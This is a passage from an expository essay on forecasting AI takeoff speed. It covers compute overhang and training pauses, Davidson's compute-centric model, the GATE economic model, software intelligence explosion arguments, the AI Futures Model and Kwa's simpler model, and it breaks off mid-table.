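A deliberate pause in training could create an overhang if manufacturers kept making chips. OpenAI's chief executive made a related argument for moving quickly in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), which says that general AI arriving soon was more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". The essay *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts this argument with Altman's efforts to expand the supply of chips. A later addition to the essay says that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5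 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

People who debate pauses often use "overhang" in a slightly different sense. *Taboo "compute overhang"* finds no agreed definition and suggests using the term for the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. To explain the worry, Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, imagines a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can suddenly train much larger systems when it ends. Heninger looked for a similar jump in the history of other technologies and found none. A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that most technologies depend mainly on research on the technology itself, whereas AI may depend on compute, which gets cheaper even if AI research stops.

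*Cruxes for overhang* argues that a pause leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and developers can then catch up to where they would have been. Suppose a three-year pause begins today. If developers resume at their old rate, every later system arrives three years late. If they catch up fully within a year, they make four years of progress in that year. A system originally due in two years then arrives in about three and a half, and one due in five years arrives on time. The essay argues that the likely outcome is somewhere between these extremes. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if they had done one of 10²⁷ the year before.

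*Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives the main argument that developers would not catch up quickly after a pause. A pause would reduce demand for chips, and with it investment in chip factories, research and the infrastructure for large training runs, many of which take time to rebuild. The essay adds that safety researchers lose time with advanced systems only if developers use up the overhang faster than takeoff would have gone without the pause. According to the essay, people who worry about overhangs already expect takeoff to last perhaps a couple of years, so their worry holds only if developers would use up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

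One commenter on the essay calculated that a three-year pause would be followed by a very large jump. Three generations of chips, each four times as good, would provide 64 times as much compute for the same money. Equal progress in algorithms would raise this to 4,096 times, and doubling spending each year would raise it to about 32,000 times. The 64-fold figure for chips is much too high, since Epoch AI measured growth in performance per dollar of 49% a year, or 3.3-fold in three years. At that rate, with algorithms improving threefold a year and spending still doubling, the jump would be about 700-fold. Uninterrupted growth at those rates would produce the same increase over three years, so the pause would only concentrate it into a single jump.

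Even 700-fold may be too high, because research could slow during a pause. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that important algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute. If algorithms did not improve at all, the jump would be about 26-fold. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggested the opposite, that researchers with limited compute would look harder for fundamentally more efficient methods and could use them at larger scale once the limit ended. The essay's author doubted this, since AI companies already have good reasons to look for such methods.

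The jump also depends on what people pause. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped only some of its training runs (Deutscher 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). The following month, *Full speed ahead* (Albertson 2026) described rapid growth in AI's supporting infrastructure despite calls for a slowdown. Customers can keep using existing models during a partial pause, so companies still have reason to buy chips. The claim that a pause would cut chip production applies better to a long, worldwide halt, which nobody has tried.

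Governments could reduce the jump by raising a limit on training compute gradually instead of removing it all at once, as *Cruxes for overhang* recommends. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. A limit that rose 1.5-fold a year would roughly keep up with the falling price of compute. At current rates of investment, though, the world's stock of chips would grow faster than the limit, so the overhang would widen every year unless governments also slowed chip production.

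## The view that compute growth carries AI past human level within a few years

Over the past decade, hardware and software have advanced together, rather than one lagging behind the other as in the overhang argument. Effective compute, which combines them, has grown about tenfold a year. A third group of forecasters expects this growth to continue while AI takes over a rising share of human work. On this view, general AI requires no single missing idea, because growth at roughly the present rate will bring AI to human level within a few years and then past it.

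### Distance divided by speed

The most detailed version of the argument is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson, who like Cotra was then at Open Philanthropy, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. AI counts as able to automate a task if companies would profit from adapting their work to use it, could do so within a year, and would have enough chips to run all the copies needed. Even the starting point would be a large economic change, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive roughly half of it, so AI that could do a fifth of their work could add about $10 trillion a year.

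Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a gap in effective compute by the speed at which AI crosses it. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every task than to train AI that can do 20% of them. He put it at four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible.

Nobody can measure this distance directly, so he combined several weak clues. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which implies about five orders of magnitude more compute. A comparison with human brains gives a lower estimate. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so by a bold extrapolation a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large needs roughly 100 times as much training compute,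 or two orders of magnitude more. If the hardest tasks require practice on work that lasts months instead of seconds, the distance exceeds five orders of magnitude.

The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows through better algorithms, cheaper compute and higher spending. Davidson assumed that investors would respond strongly once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. The table compares the growth he expected after that point, not counting any help from AI, with the recent rates that Genewein and colleagues use.

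| Source of growth | Davidson's yearly multiple | Recent yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.4 | 3 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3, rising later | 1.5 |
| Worldwide spending on AI compute | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Davidson also expected developers to triple the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run each year until they reached a limit. With this included, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later. At an average of 0.5, growth of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. In a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks, the same growth took 12 years. Both estimates exclude any help from AI.

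### How partial automation shortens takeoff

The 12 years shrink because AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and how many tasks AI can do at that level. AI then performs those tasks in chip design, software research and the wider economy. Better chips and algorithms raise effective compute directly, and a larger economy lets companies spend more. The next training run is therefore larger, so AI can do more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

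The size of the effect depends on the share of tasks that AI has taken over. If AI does half of them, people can concentrate on the other half and complete twice as many. In general, automating a share x of the tasks raises output by a factor of at least

1 ÷ (1 − x)

This gives a gain of 1.25 times when a fifth of the tasks are automated, 2 times for a half and 4 times for three quarters. The gain can be larger, because AI copies may vastly outnumber the people they replace and do far more of each automated task. How much larger depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow the work. With Davidson's best guess about that, the upper limits are the cubes of these lower limits, or about 2, 8 and 64 times.

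His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimates that AI research would already run 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast at the start of takeoff. The higher figure assumes that AI can do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy.

In the simulations, automation made the crossing about 2.5 times as fast, which cut the central case from 12 years to about five. When Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with varied inputs, the median crossing took about three years. This was partly because he discarded combinations of inputs under which AI could already have automated a noticeable part of the economy in 2023. Those combinations tended to have a long distance to cross, so discarding them lowered the median distance from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The median time also fell because AI research was easier to automate than other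 work in many runs.

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. The table gives the median doubling times in the simulations, in years.

| Time before AI can do all tasks | Compute per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Davidson notes that the output figures are too optimistic because companies in the model adopt AI without delay. His forecast is about what AI could do. He expected actual use across the economy to take about ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because companies adopt new technology slowly and people would be cautious about handing decisions to AI.

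The range around the median is wide. A tenth of the simulations crossed the gap in less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. Davidson's personal estimate had the same median but a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He expected AI to become far better than people at nearly everything within a year of general AI, mainly because AI systems would multiply the labor available for improving algorithms, though it is disputed whether algorithms alone could sustain an explosion.

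The model's forecast dates have proved less accurate than its takeoff speeds. Its median year for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave for the same distribution of compute requirements. But Davidson had adopted her cautious assumption about algorithms, and the table of growth rates shows that spending has also risen much faster than he expected. When he lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, using 2020 algorithms, the median date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

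### Crossing four orders of magnitude

A simple calculation separates the effect of growth from that of feedback. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it takes four years to cross four orders of magnitude. If algorithms stop improving and only training runs grow, fourfold a year, it takes 6.6 years. If developers get no more chips but algorithms improve threefold a year, it takes 8.4 years.

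To add feedback, suppose that each tenfold increase lets AI do another 20% of tasks, and that progress speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − x), where x is the share of tasks AI can do. At first, a given amount of progress takes 80% as long as it would without AI's help, and this percentage falls steadily to zero. The average is 40%, so the crossing is 2.5 times as fast, in line with Davidson's simulations.

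| Yearly growth in effective compute before AI's help | Years without feedback | Years with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 times (algorithms frozen) | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 times (chips frozen) | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The last column assumes that AI speeds up every source of growth. That is optimistic, because AI cannot speed up chip factory construction or investment as much as it speeds up the search for better algorithms. If tenfold growth continues and only algorithmic research gets faster, the crossing takes about 2.2 years. The figure for frozen chips also assumes that researchers can find better algorithms without more chips for experiments. None of the figures in the column account for research getting harder as it advances.

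At present growth rates, then, the conclusion that takeoff lasts a few years hardly depends on feedback, meaning AI's contribution to its own improvement. At tenfold growth a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years to close without feedback. Feedback matters much more if growth in chips slows. The size of the gap matters in every case, and it is the least certain input. Its range of one to eight orders of magnitude means a takeoff of one to eight years at the same growth rate without feedback.

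### An economy that chooses how much to invest

Davidson's model raises investment by a fixed rule. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner instead chooses how much of the world's output goes to consumption and how much to chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. The planner also divides compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running trained models, which adds digital workers to the tasks it can already do. *GATE* takes the idea of a gap in effective compute from Davidson and, in its simplest form, assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute across that gap adds the same amount of automation.

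The planner cannot buy unlimited chips at once, because a faster expansion raises the price of every chip. Factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized equipment that few companies make. In *GATE*'s formula, the cost of an expansion rises with a power of its speed, and Epoch AI considers powers above 2 realistic. With a power of 3 and the formula's other constant set to 1, adding chips at a rate that would double the stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and adding them twice as fast costs 4.3 times. The model also writes off about 30% of the stock each year as chips fail or become obsolete, so the planner has to keep buying chips to maintain the stock.

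Despite these costs, the planner invests heavily. In early results from the model, Epoch AI found that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Epoch AI later reported that the optimal AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project. The planner invests this much because full automation would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labor each year. In the default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, a figure that astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

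Their reaction is reasonable if the number is a prediction. World output normally grows about 3% a year, and nobody invested $25 trillion in 2025. Real companies compete, keep only part of the benefits of their research, and don't know how much compute full automation will take. *GATE* has optional settings for the last two problems, and using either one tends to reduce investment. The default scenario is better read as what the economy might do if investors were sure that more compute would lead to automation.

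The model is useful because it explains why spending might keep rising after it has become very large by ordinary standards. An investment of hundreds of billions of dollars is small compared with $50 trillion a year in wages. But this explanation works only if investors see enough automation along the way to believe the rest will follow.

### Ten more years at the present rate

Genewein and colleagues extend the trend further without modeling the economy. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, it could run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. They consider thousandfold growth by the end of this decade credible, given the power plants and data centers under construction. That would cover three of Davidson's four orders of magnitude. Nobody has a good way to measure what share of the economy's tasks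 AI could do, so it is hard to tell how much of the four it has already covered.

If investment slowed and growth fell from tenfold to fourfold a year after five years, effective compute would still be about 100 million times today's level after ten years. Genewein and colleagues expect roughly fourfold annual growth from better chips and algorithms alone, and they use the same rate for how fast the cost of a fixed computing job falls. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

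To show what a billion dollars of computing can already do, Genewein and colleagues point to work such as a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. They argue that if costs keep falling, almost anyone could eventually commission such work, even if AI gained no new abilities. They call this cognitive industrialization. However, newer systems may use far more compute for each task, and in fields such as computer security, attackers and defenders would both spend their savings on doing more.

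They write mainly about what happens after general AI. They describe four paths from there to superintelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years.

Continued scaling is the only path past human level with a historical record to extrapolate. Developers could train larger models, or run so many fast copies of a human-level system that the copies together outperformed any human organization. In a related path, AI systems would form their own organizations, which would need far fewer layers of hierarchy if a manager could talk to every worker at once. Researchers might also discover a new approach to AI, though nobody can predict when. The last path is AI that improves AI, which might lead to growth faster than exponential or might run out of easy gains. Progress on one path would help on the others.

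Running more artificial researchers could also offset the rising difficulty of research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. Part of that growth comes from extra spending. On a fixed budget, with costs falling fourfold a year, the same increase would take about two years. This is still much faster than training people, but it increases only the thinking part of research, and the new researchers would also need experiments.

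### One number for capability

All these forecasts use effective compute as a measure of what AI can do, which *GATE* lists among its own limitations. The measure counts algorithms that reduce the compute needed for an existing ability in the same way as algorithms that make a new ability possible. It also treats all operations as interchangeable, although some training steps can't start until earlier ones finish. *GATE* cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. The lower figure is only about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

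A more basic weakness of Davidson's framework, which it shares with Cotra's, is that it assumes enough compute would have produced general AI even with the ideas of 2020. If general AI needs an idea that no amount of compute can replace, then the gap in compute has no definite size, and dividing it by a rate of progress doesn't give a meaningful forecast.

Defenders of the approach reply that few other measurements predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues add that developers have kept extending current methods, with longer reasoning, tool use and new training stages, without having to replace them. They don't rule out that some weaknesses, such as models' tendency to present invented facts as true, will need a deeper change.

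If effective compute fails as a measure, progress will not necessarily be slower. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a sudden jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, which could carry AI across even a wide gap almost at once. Effective compute has tracked overall progress well, but it is much less reliable for predicting when AI will gain a particular ability, and a forecast of full automation has to predict when AI will gain the last ability it needs.

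### The last tasks

AI may do the first fifth of tasks by relying on strengths that are little help with the rest. It can memorize enormous amounts of text, never tires, and learns well where examples are plentiful and answers are easy to check. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* compares this with the automation of work since 1700, when most people farmed. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then, but the methods used brought nobody close to automating the rest. AI also took decades to improve from amateur to champion level in chess and Go.

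The same post gives reasons for expecting a smaller gap. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and companies usually need years to reorganize work so that a machine can do part of it. If takeoff is short, they won't have time, and AI would have to fit into jobs designed for people. An AI able to do that for a fifth of the economy's tasks might be nearly able to do whole jobs.

If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap between that level and the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks means that AI reaches 20% sooner, so it starts to help with research sooner. Takeoff is slower, but general AI arrives earlier. This argument fails if the last tasks are harder than assumed, because full automation then needs more compute while the compute needed for 20% of tasks stays the same.

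The earlier example can be changed to test how much it would matter if the last tasks were harder for AI. Suppose four orders of magnitude more compute take AI only from 20% to 90% of tasks, and the last 10% need another four. The table uses tenfold yearly growth and compares three assumptions about how much AI can speed up its own progress.

| Compute needed | No speed-up | Speed-up of at most 2 | No limit on speed-up |
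|---|---|---|---|
| Four orders to 100% | 4.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Four orders to 90%, four more to 100% | 8.0 years | 4.3 years | 2.0 years |

The hard stretch adds four years if AI does not speed up research, and about two years if the speed-up is capped at twofold. With no cap, it adds only five months, because AI that does 90% of research tasks makes progress ten times as fast. People who disagree about the last tasks may therefore be disagreeing about how much AI can speed up research. If the hard tasks include ones that AI research depends on, or if experiments cannot go faster, the hard stretch could take up most of takeoff.

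### Data

Neither Davidson's model nor *GATE* includes data as an input, though training a larger AI model usually takes more data. The amount of useful human-written text grows much more slowly than training runs do. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can also stop improving or get worse.

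Developers can partly replace missing data with compute. They can let a model work on a problem for a long time, keep the best answers and train the next model to produce answers of that quality directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero used this method, playing against itself, to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go. Models can also practice in simulated environments, and more chips allow more practice. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it, provided developers can generate data about as fast as their compute grows.

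That condition is easiest to meet in games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is hardest to meet when work can only be tested in the real world, since a company may need years to learn whether a strategy was sound and a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Davidson suggests that a fuller model would measure the gap in data as well as compute, and notes that high-quality data, unlike the other inputs, does not already double every one to three years. If the tasks that AI masters last also have the slowest feedback, a shortage of data would delay the end of takeoff, when progress is fastest in his model.

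## The view that automated research outruns hardware growth

A fourth group of forecasters expects AI to speed up its own improvement so much that growth in hardware matters less and less. In the earliest version of the argument, if the researchers who design faster computers are programs running on those computers, each generation of chips should arrive sooner than the last. In the modern version, the improvement comes from better software and requires no new chips.

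### Shrinking doubling times

In his 1985 paper, Solomonoff wrote the idea as two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that a year of spending at R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices. The constant A is 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years while c is 1, and every two years while c is 2.

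Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The growth rate depends on the square of c, so with any positive spending c becomes infinite in a finite time. That takes between four and five years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and about 21 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long, because most of the late growth comes from falling prices.

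Solomonoff's own scenario was the middle one, which starts when 10,000 human-equivalent machines cost $100 million. He expected this around 2025. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down and predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, because past improvements had come from radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

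In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky reduced the argument to a series. Suppose chip speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time, and the researchers are human-level AIs running on the chips. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast and do the next two years of work in one year, and the two years after that in six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

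This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and that the AIs are as able as the people they replace. It also assumes that no step takes a fixed amount of calendar time. If manufacturing each new generation took six months however fast the researchers thought, the doublings would take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, approaching six months each. Ten doublings would take nine years instead of just under four. Growth would settle at fourfold a year, so speed would never become infinite.

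Leitl (1996), replying on a mailing list, objected that memory was hardly getting faster and that heavier programs used up much of the gain from better processors. He also thought chip progress was already near saturation, which was wrong by decades. The past growth of computing is weak evidence about the feedback itself, because human engineers don't think faster when their computers improve. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work on the computers of 1998, and rejects the idea that chip progress would fall back to its 1998 pace.

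Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in another mailing list discussion that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback. He did not consider it a plausible scenario, since nothing justified an endless run of doublings. He also thought it left out the larger effect of researchers becoming more intelligent, not just faster. Most later versions of the argument start from the point that intelligence depends on software as well as chips.

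### Software improving software

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research and the stock of chips stopped growing. An AI developer could immediately run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up. Better software would then make the AI researchers more capable, or let more of them run on the same chips, and they would improve the software further. But each improvement would make the next one harder to find. If the added research capacity outweighs the growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

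The condition depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies more research effort than the next doubling needs, so doublings come faster and faster. If r is below 1, they slow down. The table assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast and that the first doubling takes one month.

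| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 0.71 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 months | 2.7 months |

To estimate the returns, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. The speed of improvement varies widely by field. Training efficiency for the game Go doubled every four months, four times as fast as for image classifiers. In a broader survey, nearly half of the algorithm families had barely improved in decades. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models. They treated the eight-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training efficiency as a slow estimate. The cost of running the models halved about every four months, which they treated as a fast estimate because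 some of the drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a six-month doubling time for the efficiency of both training and running.

A six-month doubling time is fourfold growth a year, so r is above 1 if research effort grew less than fourfold a year. Eth and Davidson conclude that it probably grew more slowly than that. If the number of researchers doubled every year, for example, r would be 2, with a range from 1.5 for an eight-month doubling time to 3 for a four-month one.

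The estimate could be too low, because efficiency doesn't capture new abilities, which Eth and Davidson think may have mattered more. It could also be too high, because the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every year, experiment compute quadrupled, and the two count equally toward research effort. Research effort then grew by 1.5 doublings a year and produced two doublings of efficiency, a return of 1.33. But on a fixed stock of chips, AI can increase only the labor half of the effort, so r is half of 1.33, or 0.67, which is too low for an explosion. Whether the historical record points to an explosion therefore depends on how well labor can replace compute in research.

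A new model may also need months of training before anyone can use what researchers have learned. Unlike the delay in manufacturing chips, this delay can shrink, because more efficient algorithms reach the same capability with less training. But developers who used those savings to train faster would get smaller gains from each run than if they used them to train a better model.

### Three loops with different delays

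AI could speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs, or faster chip production. Software is the quickest route because developers can install some improvements in days and others after one training run.

A better chip design must first be manufactured, and then it helps only gradually, as the new chips join the existing stock. If the stock kept growing at its 2025 rate, the new chips would make up two thirds of it after a year of full production, or one third if it grew only 1.5-fold a year.

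Chip production is the slowest loop because it depends on building new factories. AI could help to design, build and run them, but they would still have to be physically constructed. If software research runs into diminishing returns after a year or two, better and more numerous chips from the slower loops could start arriving in time to keep progress going. Davidson's 2023 model included chip research and a growing economy, whereas the best-known recent models concentrate on software.

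### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed of these models is the AI Futures Model, which simulates a leading AI company as AI takes over its research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, released it in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

AI automates coding first. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that the company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. AI then improves in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher and people are no longer needed for AI research. In the final stage, AI improves itself until it becomes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.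 This is a higher standard than general AI, which only has to match skilled humans. AI then becomes superintelligent.

Without more chips, the final stage accelerates only if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson's condition is the same, except that it concerns a larger workforce instead of better judgment.

The hardest input to estimate is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The first version of the model relied on time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this approach serviceable but badly flawed in the August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. They added two other anchors, the revenue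 of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the company's software engineers.

They prefer coding uplift and give a simple version of the calculation, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5. The gap is then 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. Raising U to 32, the full model's median, delays that date by less than four months. The date depends more on the present uplift. If u were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that probably understated the effect, the date would move to about May 2029. With Kokotajlo's original uplift estimates and the 3.5-month doubling time that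 Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would move to late 2027.

All three anchors gave similar dates, and the AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate forecasters, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. However, most of them avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

Compute enters the model in two main ways. Training compute raises effective compute, which determines what AI can do. Experiment compute limits research, so automating more coding helps less and less as coders wait for chips to run their experiments. In August the forecasters began to simulate the leading company's training runs. A software improvement now has no effect until a model has been trained with it, which slows takeoff somewhat.

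The model assumes that growth in compute and human staff will slow in later years. The AI Futures Project explains that if the Automated Coder does not arrive soon, the remaining probability spreads over many more years. This is the same effect as in the compute-threshold forecasts, even though most of the progress in the simulations comes from software.

The model leaves out automated hardware research and any unusual acceleration in chip production. Halstead wrote in the August revision that including them would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. To adjust his forecast, he capped takeoff at ten, five or two years in many of the simulations. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make takeoff last at least six months. The omission therefore has little effect on forecasts of a takeoff lasting months, but a large effect on simulations where software progress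 stalls.

The forecasts have moved earlier throughout 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than expected, and Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one. In August the dates moved only slightly. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, somewhat below the model's output. All the August forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible.

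### Grading AI 2027

The group also had an older forecast to check, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. When they published it in April 2025, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened. They measured each metric's pace relative to the prediction, so 0.5 means it advanced half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 0.65. Their August revision put it at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on which metrics they counted and how they averaged them. At a steady pace of 0.75, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 0.6, in early 2028.

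The average hides large differences. Events had not followed the scenario's chapter on mid-2026, in which China centralizes its AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority. In August, AI's effect on the speed of software research was much further behind schedule than most metrics, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of that effect at the scenario's start. This metric is one of the most important because research speed drives an intelligence explosion, while accurate forecasts of revenue or benchmark scores are only indirect evidence for one.

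### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its results can depend heavily on a few of them. Thomas Kwa of METR found that one, describing how quickly each further doubling of time horizon gets easier, could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published a model with eight parameters and no time horizons, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has three equations:

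S′ = R × S^(1−β)

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, and S′ is how fast it rises. R is research output, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponent β sets how much harder research gets as software improves, while α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute to output. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises beyond that point.

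In Kwa's model, automating a fraction f of research tasks multiplies human labor by 1 ÷ (1 − f), the lower limit in Davidson's 2023 model. The resulting research improves the software. Better software (S) and more compute (C) raise effective compute, C × S, which lets AI do more tasks. Kwa deliberately made the model conservative by assuming that AI never takes over every task, that automated tasks can't make up for slow human ones, and that AI doesn't develop superhuman research taste.

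Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and half of research tasks in January 2026 and that software was improving fivefold a year. In his model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its growth slows gradually from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Kwa concludes that existing trends would produce extremely powerful AI even without full automation.

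The result depends most on β, how quickly research gets harder, and v, how quickly automation rises with capability. Kwa found that 99% automation comes after 2036 only if β is high and v is low. The relative weight given to labor and compute has little effect on the date, because both are growing fast.

But growth in compute has a large effect. Compute appears in the equations twice, since it helps to produce research and also makes the resulting AI more capable. At the midpoints of Kwa's parameter ranges, three years of 2.6-fold growth in compute multiply research output by about seven, while raising automation from 37.5% to 99% multiplies it by only 2.4. The table shows the equations' results if compute stops growing while staff numbers follow Kwa's assumptions.

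| Compute | Share of AI research automated by January 2035 |
|---|---|
| Grows as Kwa assumes | 99.6% |
| Stops growing in January 2029 | 96% |
| Stops growing in January 2026 | 74% |

In this model, automated research mostly adds to hardware growth rather than outrunning it. A software intelligence explosion would require α to be larger than β. Kwa's α is at most 0.35 and his β is at least 0.3, so the condition holds only when α is near the top of its range and β is near the bottom. Kwa's result differs from Eth and Davidson's mostly because the two analyses credit chips with different shares of past progress.

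### The November 2026 revision

In November 2026 METR published an estimate that progress inside Anthropic was running at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August progress on this measure had looked far behind it.

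Neither model predicted this. In the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In Kwa's model, AI would have raised research output only about 1.2-fold by then with midpoint parameters, and reaching 1.7-fold requires nearly every relevant parameter to be at the fast end of its range.

The forecasters responded by moving their dates sharply. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November all of the update's authors expected one in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

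| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
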